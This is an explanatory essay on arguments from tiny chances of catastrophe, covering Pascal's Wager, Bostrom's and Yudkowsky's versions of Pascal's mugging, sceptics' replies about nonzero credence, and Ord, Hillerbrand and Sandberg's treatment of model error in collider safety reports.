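# Tiny chances of catastrophe: when they justify action and how sceptics answer

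## What is the argument from a tiny chance of catastrophe?

The argument from a tiny chance of catastrophe is that people should act to prevent a disaster, however unlikely it is, if nobody can rule it out and it would be enormously bad. Versions of the argument appear in debates about religion, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, particle physics and artificial intelligence. It belongs to two branches of philosophy, epistemology (the study of what to believe and how strongly) and decision theory (the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain).

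A blunt example comes from the 1970s controversy over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* recounts an argument that the philosopher Stich criticised in 1978 and attributed to the writer Mazzocchi. The argument was that the research could produce a killer bacterium against which humans would be helpless, so it should be totally banned if this scenario "has even the smallest possibility of occurring". Mazzocchi neither estimated the probability nor set a threshold for it. This kind of reasoning can be called the nonzero-chance argument.

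### Credence, stakes and expected value

A person's credence in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The stakes are how much people would lose or gain if the claim were true. Expected value combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a house is worth 300,000 dollars and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in any given year. The expected loss is 300 dollars a year. In money terms, buying full cover therefore has the better expected value if it costs 250 dollars a year, but not if it costs 400. Real premiums usually exceed the expected loss because insurers have to cover their costs. People sensibly pay them anyway, because losing the whole house is more than a thousand times worse than losing 300 dollars. Decision theorists therefore use expected utility,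 where utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, list car insurance and carrying an umbrella among the ordinary uses of the theory.

A homeowner who insures for forty years at those odds has about a 96% chance of never having a fire, yet nobody thinks she is foolish to buy the insurance. That a disaster will probably never happen is therefore not by itself a reason against paying for protection. The nonzero-chance argument starts from this common-sense point.

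### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The probability of the catastrophe is above zero.
2. The loss, if the catastrophe happened, would be enormous.
3. The probability multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of acting.
4. The proposed action lowers the probability and creates no comparable danger of its own.
5. One should do whatever has the best expected value.

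Therefore, one should take the proposed action.

In live debate, people tend to state premises 1 and 2 and then jump to the conclusion, skipping premise 3, which does not follow from them. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing ten billion lives is an expected loss of one hundredth of a life, which would justify very little. To know whether the expected loss is large, we need to know how far above zero the probability is, not just that it is above zero.

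Premise 4 is easy to overlook too. A ban on recombinant DNA research would have removed one danger and also the medicines that came out of the research, human insulin among them. Even a harmless precaution may achieve little. If a sprinkler system cuts the chance of losing the house from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it saves 150 dollars a year in expectation and not 300. What counts is the difference made, the change in the catastrophe's probability that the action brings about. Let p be the probability without the action, q the probability with it, L the loss and C the cost. The sum that premises 3 and 4 must jointly support is then

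(p − q) × L > C

and a large value of p × L does not guarantee it. Someone can be right that a catastrophe is worth worrying about and still have no action to offer that passes this test.

### Pascal's Wager

The ancestor of all this is an argument for religious belief. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician, left it among the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing, or taking steps towards belief, is the best bet. In the modern reconstruction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the choice looks like this, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are ordinary finite numbers:

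| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the credence that God exists. Wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite for any positive p, however small. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility. So anyone who gives God's existence some positive probability should wager for God. An infinite prize fills the gap in premise 3, because when the value at stake is infinite, one only needs to know that the probability is above zero.

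But the infinite reward creates a problem for Pascal's argument. The philosophers Duff and Hájek pointed out that a person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, and her expected reward would be the same, because half of infinity is still infinity. Going to have a hamburger would be just as good, since there is some chance that she will end up wagering for God afterwards. Every option with any chance of leading to the wager is equally good, so the premises no longer single out the wager itself. Another problem, known as the many-gods objection, is that other possible gods might reward the opposite choice.

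A defender can avoid the trouble with infinity by making the reward finite. Hájek and Jackson note that the Wager only has to persuade actual people. There are finitely many of them, so among those who give God's existence a positive probability, someone gives the smallest. A finite reward large enough to outweigh that person's doubt will outweigh everyone else's. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager then has a lower expected value than wagering outright, as it should, and the argument still applies to anyone with a nonzero credence. It also no longer depends on God in particular, since it works with any sufficiently large finite prize or any sufficiently large loss.

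### The finite version: five dollars and 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, gave the finite problem its name and best-known form. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our (simulated) world to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. Nobody could write this number out in ordinary digits, even using every atom in the known universe, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

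Yudkowsky's worry was about Solomonoff induction, a theory of belief that formalises Occam's razor. On this theory, the longer the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis, the lower its prior (its probability before one counts the evidence). The stranger's story is complicated, so its prior is tiny, but "3^^^^3" takes almost no space to describe. Adding a caret barely lengthens the story, so its prior barely drops, while the number of victims grows enormously. Yudkowsky imagined a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

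Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that would carry out such calculations literally and so obey any prankster who named a large enough number. A person would just laugh, and Yudkowsky thought that was the right response. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay. But he could not say what rule lay behind that response, and he ended by asking for help.

### How the mugger gets the wallet

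Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a three-page dialogue between a mugger and Pascal. The numbers are much smaller than Yudkowsky's. The dialogue is interesting because it shows how a person who believes none of the mugger's story talks himself into paying.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his promise. Pascal says 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents.

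A mugger promises Pascal a larger sum later in return for his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal sensibly gives less credence to larger promises. He says there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that he would see a promised 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would see 20,000, and he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

So the mugger changes his offer. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility and measures utility by adding up the happy days in his life. Pascal confirms this and adds that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good to him as 1,000, and that he is not averse to risk and does not value later days less than earlier ones. The mugger then says he has magical powers and can grant any finite amount of utility, so his lack of money is no longer a reason to doubt him.

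The mugger asks whether it is possible that he is telling the truth. Pascal admits that it is, but gives it a very low probability. The mugger asks "how low a probability exactly?", reminds him that "we are all fallible" and offers some evidence that he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension: his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes. Pascal settles on one in a quadrillion (1 in 10¹⁵). The mugger remarks that this shows a lot of confidence in Pascal's ability to tell a liar from an honest man, but accepts the figure. He then asks how probable it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal reasons that if the powers are real, it is not much more of a stretch for the mugger to be honest, and says one in 10 quadrillion.

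What remains is multiplication. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger calls that amount 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion:

- expected gain: 10¹⁸ happy days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 Utils
- certain cost: 1 Util
- surplus: 99 Utils, or "nearly 100", as the mugger puts it

Pascal says he sees no flaw in the mathematics. His last objection is that he has come to distrust arguments involving infinity. The mugger assures him that everything on offer is finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

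If Pascal made a mistake, it is hard to spot, because each concession looks harmless when he makes it. Admitting that something is possible has no consequences in ordinary talk, and most people would feel dogmatic refusing. But once Pascal puts a number on the possibility, it can be multiplied by the size of the promised reward. The appeal to fallibility discourages him from choosing a lower number by making it sound arrogant. The order of the questions also matters, because the mugger gets a probability that covers *any* promise before naming the promise. When the offer was 20,000 livres, Pascal revised his credence after hearing the figure. When the offer is happy days, he has already committed himself to a credence that ignores the size of the claim, and he doesn't revise it.

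The same exchange occurs in real debates, usually with a threatened loss instead of a promised gain. The philosopher David Thorstad names a closely related tactic in the title of a 2025 post on his blog Reflective Altruism, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The post criticizes a passage by Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that 99% confidence in a model with low stakes does not show that the stakes are low in expectation. If some other model implies extremely high stakes and deserves even 1% credence, he argues, then the expected stakes are high. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves open whether a given model deserves the 1%. Someone who grants 1% because it seems the polite minimum has granted a hundred trillion times as much as Pascal did.

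The same reasoning applies without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson suggest picking a random person from the crowd in a stadium. There is some probability that this person would also repay a wallet with an immense reward, so perhaps one should hand it over, and then do the same with the next person. Anyone who accepts the mugger's calculation has to explain why they don't keep giving wallets to strangers.

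### Measured risks and claims that nobody can check

Small probabilities can be worth acting on. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, collected cases in which people act on them and are considered reasonable. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are rarer than one in a million flights, but pilots still rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. Astronomers track asteroids although, by Lewis's figures, the probability of a "planet killer" striking is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis, who works on catastrophic risks, proposes a conservative threshold of one in a million, at or above which nobody should dismiss a risk as a Pascal's mugging. He allows that different rules may apply to probabilities far below that, such as 10⁻⁶⁰.

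The size of the chance is probably not the main issue, though. A reader who replied to Lewis argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction could deserve to be taken at face value if it came from a good statistical model based on long astronomical observation. Hájek and Jackson retell a case by the philosopher Kaczmarek that supports this view. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and she will release it in exchange for a wallet if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance is minute, but paying her still seems much more reasonable than paying the mugger. One natural explanation is that people know what snow is, have records of when it falls, and can say roughly how rare it is in Los Angeles.

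Pascal has no comparable evidence for his figure of one in 10 quadrillion. Had he said 10⁻³⁰ instead, the same offer would have been worth a trillionth of a happy day, and he would have kept his wallet. He had no way to tell which number was better. He couldn't check the stakes either, and the mugger could raise them at will, so if Pascal had named the lower figure, the mugger would only have needed to promise more. An airline's engineers, by contrast, count failures, and if their estimate is off by a factor of a hundred, the accident record will show it. The size of the loss is also known, because an aeroplane holds a known number of people.

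Most disputed cases lie between the aeroplane and the alley. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an essay on the feared effects of nanotechnology, separates decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they know them too poorly to use or not at all. He calls an argument that rests only on what *can* happen a "mere possibility argument". Some of these arguments can be strengthened when they are challenged. In his example, one person warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill, and the smoker replies that the newspapers have lately said the same about eggs, meat and milk. The first speaker answers that the dangers in food are all quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers prematurely. The smoker's reply then fails because the warning rests on a measured risk rather than a mere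 possibility.

Often no such figure exists, and a warning may deserve attention all the same. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think it is loaded. He should still listen when someone says that it might be. (Of course, not pulling the trigger costs him nothing, which is seldom true of the precautions people fight over.)

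The problem still arises in physics. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers the possibility that some alternative to quantum theory is true. Its author reports that even if his credence were a thousand times smaller, the product of probability and impact would be large enough to justify research programmes, unless worries about Pascal's mugging require scaling it down very substantially. He therefore requires anyone relying on such a product to have three things that Pascal lacked when he paid the mugger: a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of rival hypotheses whose products are as large or larger.

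### Which premise each reply attacks

Sceptics have challenged all five premises. Some dispute premise 1, that the probability is above zero, by arguing that certain claims deserve a credence of exactly zero, or that a person should decline to give any probability on some matters. This stops the mugger at his opening question but risks dogmatism.

Few people deny that the end of humanity would be an enormous loss, so premise 2 gets less attention. The main reply to it is that utility is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Past that limit, a mugger gains nothing by threatening more victims or promising more happy days.

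People who accept that the catastrophe is possible but dispute its probability challenge premise 3, that probability times loss exceeds the cost. They may argue that the evidence supports a probability far lower than any a person would think to name. Or they may argue that the probability should fall at least as fast as the claimed stakes rise, which generalises Pascal's answer about the 20,000 livres.

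Critics of premise 4 say that the proposed action might just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, or that it would make too small a difference to matter. The many-gods objection to Pascal is one example. Disputes over precaution are often about premise 4 too, because bans and delays also harm people.

That leaves premise 5, the rule of maximising expected value. Some philosophers would amend it so that probabilities below a threshold count as zero. They can cite the St Petersburg game, a gamble with infinite expected value that most people would not pay more than 20 dollars to play. But it is hard to find a replacement rule that does not lead to conclusions at least as strange as handing over the wallet.

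Someone can also defend a warning without defending the argument, by claiming that the probability of the catastrophe was never tiny. That claim has to be judged case by case, and it is the main point in dispute when critics call a particular warning Pascalian, meaning that its force comes only from the size of the stakes.

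## Must a sceptic admit that the chance is above zero?

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gets into trouble by admitting that the mugger might be telling the truth and then agreeing to estimate the probability. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger makes the same demand with a less exotic story. He says that buying him a two-pound pint might decide whether the brewery, supposedly also a vaccine company, can produce a vaccine. Pascal calls this ludicrous. The mugger replies, "Precisely how ridiculous do you think it is?" and Pascal says one in a million. He could have said zero instead, or refused to answer.

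### The case for conceding

A respectable principle called regularity supports the mugger's demand. As Pruss states it in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012), an ideally rational person gives probability zero only to what is impossible. In the slides for his talk *Staying Regular?*, Hájek gives the everyday version as "If it can happen, then it has a chance of happening", and counts Carnap, Savage and Lewis among the principle's supporters.

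The statistician Dennis Lindley gave closely related advice: people should keep a little probability even for the moon's being made of green cheese. Otherwise they would not change their minds even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken.

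Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, a prior of zero gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

whatever the evidence is, provided that E itself had some probability. Now take someone whose prior for the green cheese is one in a million. If the samples are a billion times more probable on the cheese hypothesis than without it (a likelihood ratio of a billion), she ends up at odds of about a thousand to one in favour. A person who started at zero sees the same samples and stays at zero.

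Cromwell's rule gives a good reason not to assign a probability of zero to anything that evidence could settle, because someone who starts at zero can never learn that she was wrong. But any positive number satisfies the rule. Someone who starts at 10⁻³⁰ can still learn that she was wrong, though she needs more evidence than someone who starts higher.

### Possible events with probability zero

Regularity has critics even as an ideal. An infinitely thin dart thrown at a line, with every point equally likely to be hit, has to land somewhere and could land on any point. Yet no point can have a positive probability. If each had a probability of one in a million, two million points together would have a probability of two, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any other positive number because the line has infinitely many points. Standard probability theory therefore gives each point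 a probability of zero. Hájek and Jackson add the physical example of a radium atom, which might decay at exactly noon even though the probability of that is also zero.

Lewis and others reply that each point could have an infinitesimal probability, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek describes the resulting debate as an arms race, in which the critic then imagines a line with too many points for each to have a positive probability, even with infinitesimals. Pruss proved that the critic can always win, because whatever set of numbers the theory uses as probabilities, a large enough set of possible outcomes will include some that cannot have a positive probability. A defender could choose a richer number system for each new case, but standard theory fixes in advance which numbers count as probabilities.

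Hájek also asks what "possible" means in the principle. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but nobody has to take it seriously. There could have been no thinking beings, but anyone who wonders whether there are any can be certain that there are. The version he finds most plausible covers only live possibilities, roughly those that a person is not already certain are false. He thinks the dart example refutes even that version. It also gives a determined sceptic little reason to admit a chance above zero, because she can reply that she *is* certain the mugger is lying. Others may think her dogmatic, but she does not violate this form of regularity.

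The dart shows that a possible event can have a probability of zero, but it gives no reason to think that any particular catastrophe does. The dart has a probability of zero of hitting a given point because there are infinitely many equally likely points. A claim such as "an engineered germ kills a billion people this century" could come true in a great many ways, so it is more like a stretch of the line than a single point. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that the usual examples, such as endless coin tosses and perfectly continuous spinners, do not come up in scientific practice, though he thinks some other cases do.

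The sceptic could answer that the chance is infinitesimal. An infinitesimal multiplied by any finite number is still infinitesimal, so Pascal could truthfully say "above zero" and still keep his wallet, however many happy days the mugger promised. But no finite likelihood ratio can raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one, so the astronauts could not persuade him any more than they could persuade someone who says zero.

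### From "I might be wrong" to a number

The mugger reminds Pascal that people are fallible. This is a reason against certainty that doesn't depend on regularity, which the mugger never mentions, and it applies even to mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but Hájek and Jackson point out that a person should still not give it a credence of 0 or 1.

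But admitting that he might be wrong gives Pascal only an upper limit on the chance that the mugger's story is true, and the mugger needs a lower limit. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he is badly wrong about how the world works. That chance has to cover every way of being badly wrong, including the ones in which he is dreaming, the ones in which magicians exist but never pay their debts, and countless others that he has not thought of. The mugger being an honest visitor from the Seventh Dimension is only one of them, so its chance could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. To set a lower limit above zero, someone has to offer a reason for believing this story in particular.

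The mugger thinks his word must count at least a little in his favour. Hiller and Hasan (2023) disagree in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a dialogue that picks up where Bostrom's Pascal is about to name his odds. They argue that a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly bother with 10 livres, whereas an ordinary swindler would. The request for the wallet is therefore more likely if the mugger has no powers, so it should lower Pascal's credence that he has them. The argument does not apply to every warning. An engineer is much more likely to say that a dam may fail if something is wrong with it, so her warning is good evidence.

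### Saying zero

If a sceptic puts the chance at zero, the expected value is also zero, however large the finite prize. Zero is the correct chance for a contradiction. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal points out that "any promise" might include a round square chocolate cake, and the mugger has to agree to promise only possible things.

For anything else, the sceptic should check whether her credence is really zero. If she would start to wonder whether the mugger was telling the truth after he snapped his fingers and the moon disappeared, her credence was never zero, because no evidence could have raised it from zero. Most people who say "no chance" probably mean that the chance is too small to bother with, which is a claim about what to do and needs a different defence.

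Even a chance of exactly zero does not settle every choice. Hájek imagines a free ticket that pays a million dollars only if the dart lands exactly on the midpoint of the line. Its expected value is zero, the same as having no ticket, yet he thinks having it is clearly better. He is surely right, since the ticket is free and could conceivably pay. But even a penny would be too much to pay for it, so the example gives no reason to hand the mugger the larger sum he asks for.

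### Declining to answer, or giving a range

Someone may feel that she has no basis for assigning any probability. Philosophers call this a credence gap, or an undefined probability. Hájek and Jackson compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which we know nothing, and suggest that a person with no evidence about God's existence might be in the same position as someone considering the unknown coin. The expected-value argument for paying requires a probability to multiply, so it does not apply to someone who has none.

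But without a probability, the expected-value argument for keeping the wallet cannot begin either. Hájek gives the example of another free ticket, which pays a million dollars if a proposition that has no probability is true. Taking the ticket is obviously sensible, but expected utility theory cannot rank taking it against refusing it. Hiller and Hasan's mugger also asks what else Pascal would refuse to give probabilities for, and why. If Pascal declines only when an answer might cost him money, he is being evasive. If he declines whenever his evidence is thin, he will be stuck on many decisions he cannot avoid.

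A less drastic answer is to give a range of probabilities. Hájek and Jackson ask for the probability that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Few people would say 0.6432, and many could not even say whether it is more or less than a half. Philosophers call such a credence imprecise. In Hiller and Hasan's version of the mugging, Pascal gives the mugger a range from "infinitesimally above zero" to one in 10 quadrillion, but refuses to give the proper lower bound the mugger wants.

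With Bostrom's prize of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, Pascal can expect to gain 100 days for the one he gives up if the chance is at the top of his range. At the bottom, he loses a day. Paying is therefore the better choice on some of the probabilities he allows and the worse choice on others. Hájek has argued that Pascal's Wager fails if a person may have a range that includes zero. Defenders of regularity reply that a range for a genuine possibility must stop short of zero. That reply matters a great deal for the Wager, where the reward is infinite, but hardly at all for the mugger's offer, where it is finite. Paying the mugger looks like a bad deal at the bottom of the range whether the range reaches zero or stops just above it.

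If Pascal must pay only when paying is better at every point in the range, he may either keep his wallet or hand it over. A more cautious rule is to compare the options by their worst expected value in the range. Under that rule he refuses, because paying might leave him one happy day worse off and refusing leaves him no worse off.

But the mugger might instead threaten to *take away* 1,000 quadrillion happy days unless Pascal pays. At the top of the probability range, refusing means an expected loss of 100 days, while paying means losing one. If paying would remove the threat, Pascal should pay under the same cautious rule. Warnings about catastrophe concern losses, so a cautious sceptic cannot dismiss them just because her range reaches down to zero. She also needs a reason why the top of the range should be low.

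### Waiting for the whole claim

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a reply printed directly after Bostrom's dialogue, begins with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Nobody would want to play if they had to go first. In the next game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The second player can still win by naming any number larger than n, even though this game looks more mathematical. The mugging has the same structure, with Pascal's odds as 1 in n and the mugger's prize as m.

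Baumann thinks Pascal should assign lower odds to larger promises, and so denies that he can have one probability that holds whatever the mugger promises. Bostrom's Pascal had reasoned this way about the 20,000 livres, and Baumann finds it interesting that the mugger did not object at that point.

"Every promise has some chance above zero" does not entail "there is some chance above zero such that every promise is at least that likely". The numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive, but no positive number is smaller than all of them. (*Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification*, a forum post, introduces the distinction by noting that a person whom everybody likes need not like everybody.) Regularity supports at most the first statement. The mugger needs the second, because he wants odds that will still hold when he names his prize.

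In the first part of Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal is willing to give odds on a particular reward but not on "any promise". The mugger assures him that he can always lower his odds after hearing the promise, and Pascal agrees. But before naming a figure, Pascal realises that whatever lower bound he set, the mugger could promise something even less likely, and in such a game "the person who goes second can always win". So he refuses to give odds until he has heard the reward they apply to, and the mugger says he understands.

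The mugger's assurance undermines his own trick. Pascal should give his odds before hearing the prize only if he may revise them afterwards, in which case the first figure does not bind him.

Gwern Branwen, in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, thinks that Baumann barely justifies refusing to go first, and offers a reason of his own. He argues that because there are infinitely many possible promises, giving each one at least some minimum nonzero probability would produce an absurd total. This would work if the promises were like tickets in a lottery that only one ticket can win. But Pascal is asking how likely the mugger is to deliver *if* he promises a certain amount, and the probabilities for different amounts don't have to add up to one. A perfectly reliable friend, for example, would be certain to deliver any amount he promised.

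*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, another forum post, raises a more serious objection to Baumann. The mugger would use the same magic to provide a large reward as a small one, so Pascal's credence should depend on how likely the mugger is to have that magic, not on the size of the promise. If so, Pascal gains nothing by waiting to hear the offer before he gives his odds. He hears the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days, gives the same odds as before and loses his wallet. Speaking second protects him only if bigger claims deserve smaller probabilities.

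A sceptic in a public debate has a simpler reason to hear the whole claim before giving a probability. If she is asked about the chance that a new technology "goes badly wrong", she may say 5%, thinking of accidents and lawsuits. Her opponent can then multiply that 5% by the death of everyone on Earth, though she would have given a different number if he had asked about that outcome.

### Giving a number and keeping the wallet

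A sceptic can also give a number and deny that she should therefore act. Balfour's Pascal puts the chance at one in a million but says he doesn't see how buying the pint could achieve much in expectation. The mugger then has to show how much is at stake and what difference the pint would make. Later in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal allows the mugger a tiny chance but keeps his wallet, arguing that he is just as likely to receive the happy days if he refuses.

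A sceptic who gives this answer might lose the argument. If her estimate of the chance is well founded and the stakes are real, the expected harm may outweigh the drawbacks of acting. She will then have to act, or explain why she should not go by expected value.

People also make the opposite mistake of taking a possibility seriously just because its chance is above zero. Yudkowsky gives an example in *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He told a man who doubted evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA, and the man suggested that this might be a coincidence. When Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like 2 to the power of 750 million to one, the man replied, "But there's still a chance, right?"

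Yudkowsky thinks people draw a sharp line between "no chance" and a tiny chance that is "worth keeping track of". He argues that once people have calculated an absurdly small probability, they are already keeping track of it, and that nobody can feel how small such a number is. A LessWrong commenter compared the man in *But There's Still a Chance, Right?* to a lawyer preparing his closing speech. On this reading, the man wanted to be able to say that Yudkowsky had admitted there was a chance, without mentioning its size. A nonzero probability would then give people "social permission" to say that something might happen.

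Yudkowsky concedes that his own figure made him sound more certain than he should have been. He cannot remember where he got it, and people who calculate odds like that are wrong far more often than the odds imply. The estimate of 98% also later fell to 95%. But his overconfidence is not evidence for the coincidence theory, which would need some evidence of its own before it could compete with common ancestry.

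### What the concession commits a sceptic to

A sceptic who says the chance is above zero admits that she is not certain the claim is false. She should also be able to say what kind of evidence would raise her credence. And if her credence is an ordinary number, however small, some finite loss would be so large that her credence multiplied by that loss exceeds what she would give up by acting. The mugger exploits this last commitment, but it requires her to hand over her wallet only if she also accepts the argument's other four premises.

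But she has not named a number or accepted a minimum probability for claims that nobody has stated yet. Suppose the burden of a precaution is equivalent to losing 1,000 lives, and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The precaution is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 8 million. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, removing a hundredth of the danger is enough. If it is 1 in a trillion, even removing all of the danger falls far short. Both probabilities are above zero, so anyone who wants the precaution still has to give evidence that the true figure is closer to 1 in 10,000.

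## How small a probability can anyone justify?

A sceptic who admits that a catastrophe is possible can still win the argument if its probability is one in a trillion. Her opponent may reply that nobody can justify a probability that small. Bostrom's mugger hinted at this when he remarked on how much Pascal must trust his own judgement to say one in a quadrillion. Three Oxford researchers made the point much better in 2008, writing about scientific safety reports.

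### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) think it would be naive for a reader to accept a report's estimate that some catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the scientists' argument is sound*, and they may have made a mistake. Among a billion arguments that all seemed watertight, many would probably be flawed.

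Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given a sound argument. The second half of the sum is the contribution of model error, the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is itself wrong. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose she also thinks disaster would be unlikely even then, and puts that at 1 in 1,000 too. The sum is

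- if the argument is sound: 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- if it is flawed: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million
- in total: just over one in a million

That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second line. If the scientists refined their original estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about a tenth of one percent. Declaring the catastrophe impossible would also barely change the total, because it would set the first line to zero and leave the second unchanged.

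The correction matters only when the estimate is extreme and the stakes are very high. If an estimate is 10%, a small allowance for error leaves it at about 10%. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, but an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about. The correction can also lower a probability, since an argument that some disaster is 99.9999% certain can be flawed as well.

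### How often careful people get it wrong

To support the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had withdrawn about 6 papers in every 100,000, but a statistical model gives an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. The researchers treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious error, because many flawed papers are never withdrawn. They also look at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, although a patient's life may depend on it. Risk analysts probably make fewer errors in their arithmetic than hospital staff do and have more time to check, but it is hard to believe they are thousands of times more reliable.

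An estimate can be wrong because of a slip in the calculation, an omission from the model or a mistake in the background theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed a member of its crew. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the Earth, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

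These examples show that experts make large errors even when they know the stakes are high, but they don't establish a rate. The published error rates measure different things. One survey of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors, and very few errors of that kind would make a deadly machine look safe. In the formula, an argument counts as flawed only if a mistake removes its support for the small probability. So 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for a careful paper, though 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 would not be obviously wrong.

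### The Large Hadron Collider

The test case in *Probing the Improbable* was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on near Geneva. Otto Rössler, a German chemist, had sued to stop it because he feared it could create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth. Leben (2020) recalls in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that most physicists called this extremely unlikely but none called it utterly impossible.

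Their main evidence was a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, and many of these collisions are far more energetic than anything an accelerator can produce. The Moon has survived them, and if such a collision could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see the results. This is much better evidence than an opinion about what seems plausible, because it comes from an enormous number of trials. As a rule of thumb, when something has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. Three thousand uneventful trials therefore support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000, and three billion support a limit of about 1 in a billion.

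Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are not quite the same test as a collider, because whatever they create flies off at great speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products may move slowly enough to stay and do damage. Physicists addressed this problem when they assessed the safety of an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The worry there was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of exotic matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues (1999) considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets they produced would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic field and end up inside newly forming stars. Dangerous strangelets would destroy those stars, so the number of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen. They concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year of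 operation.

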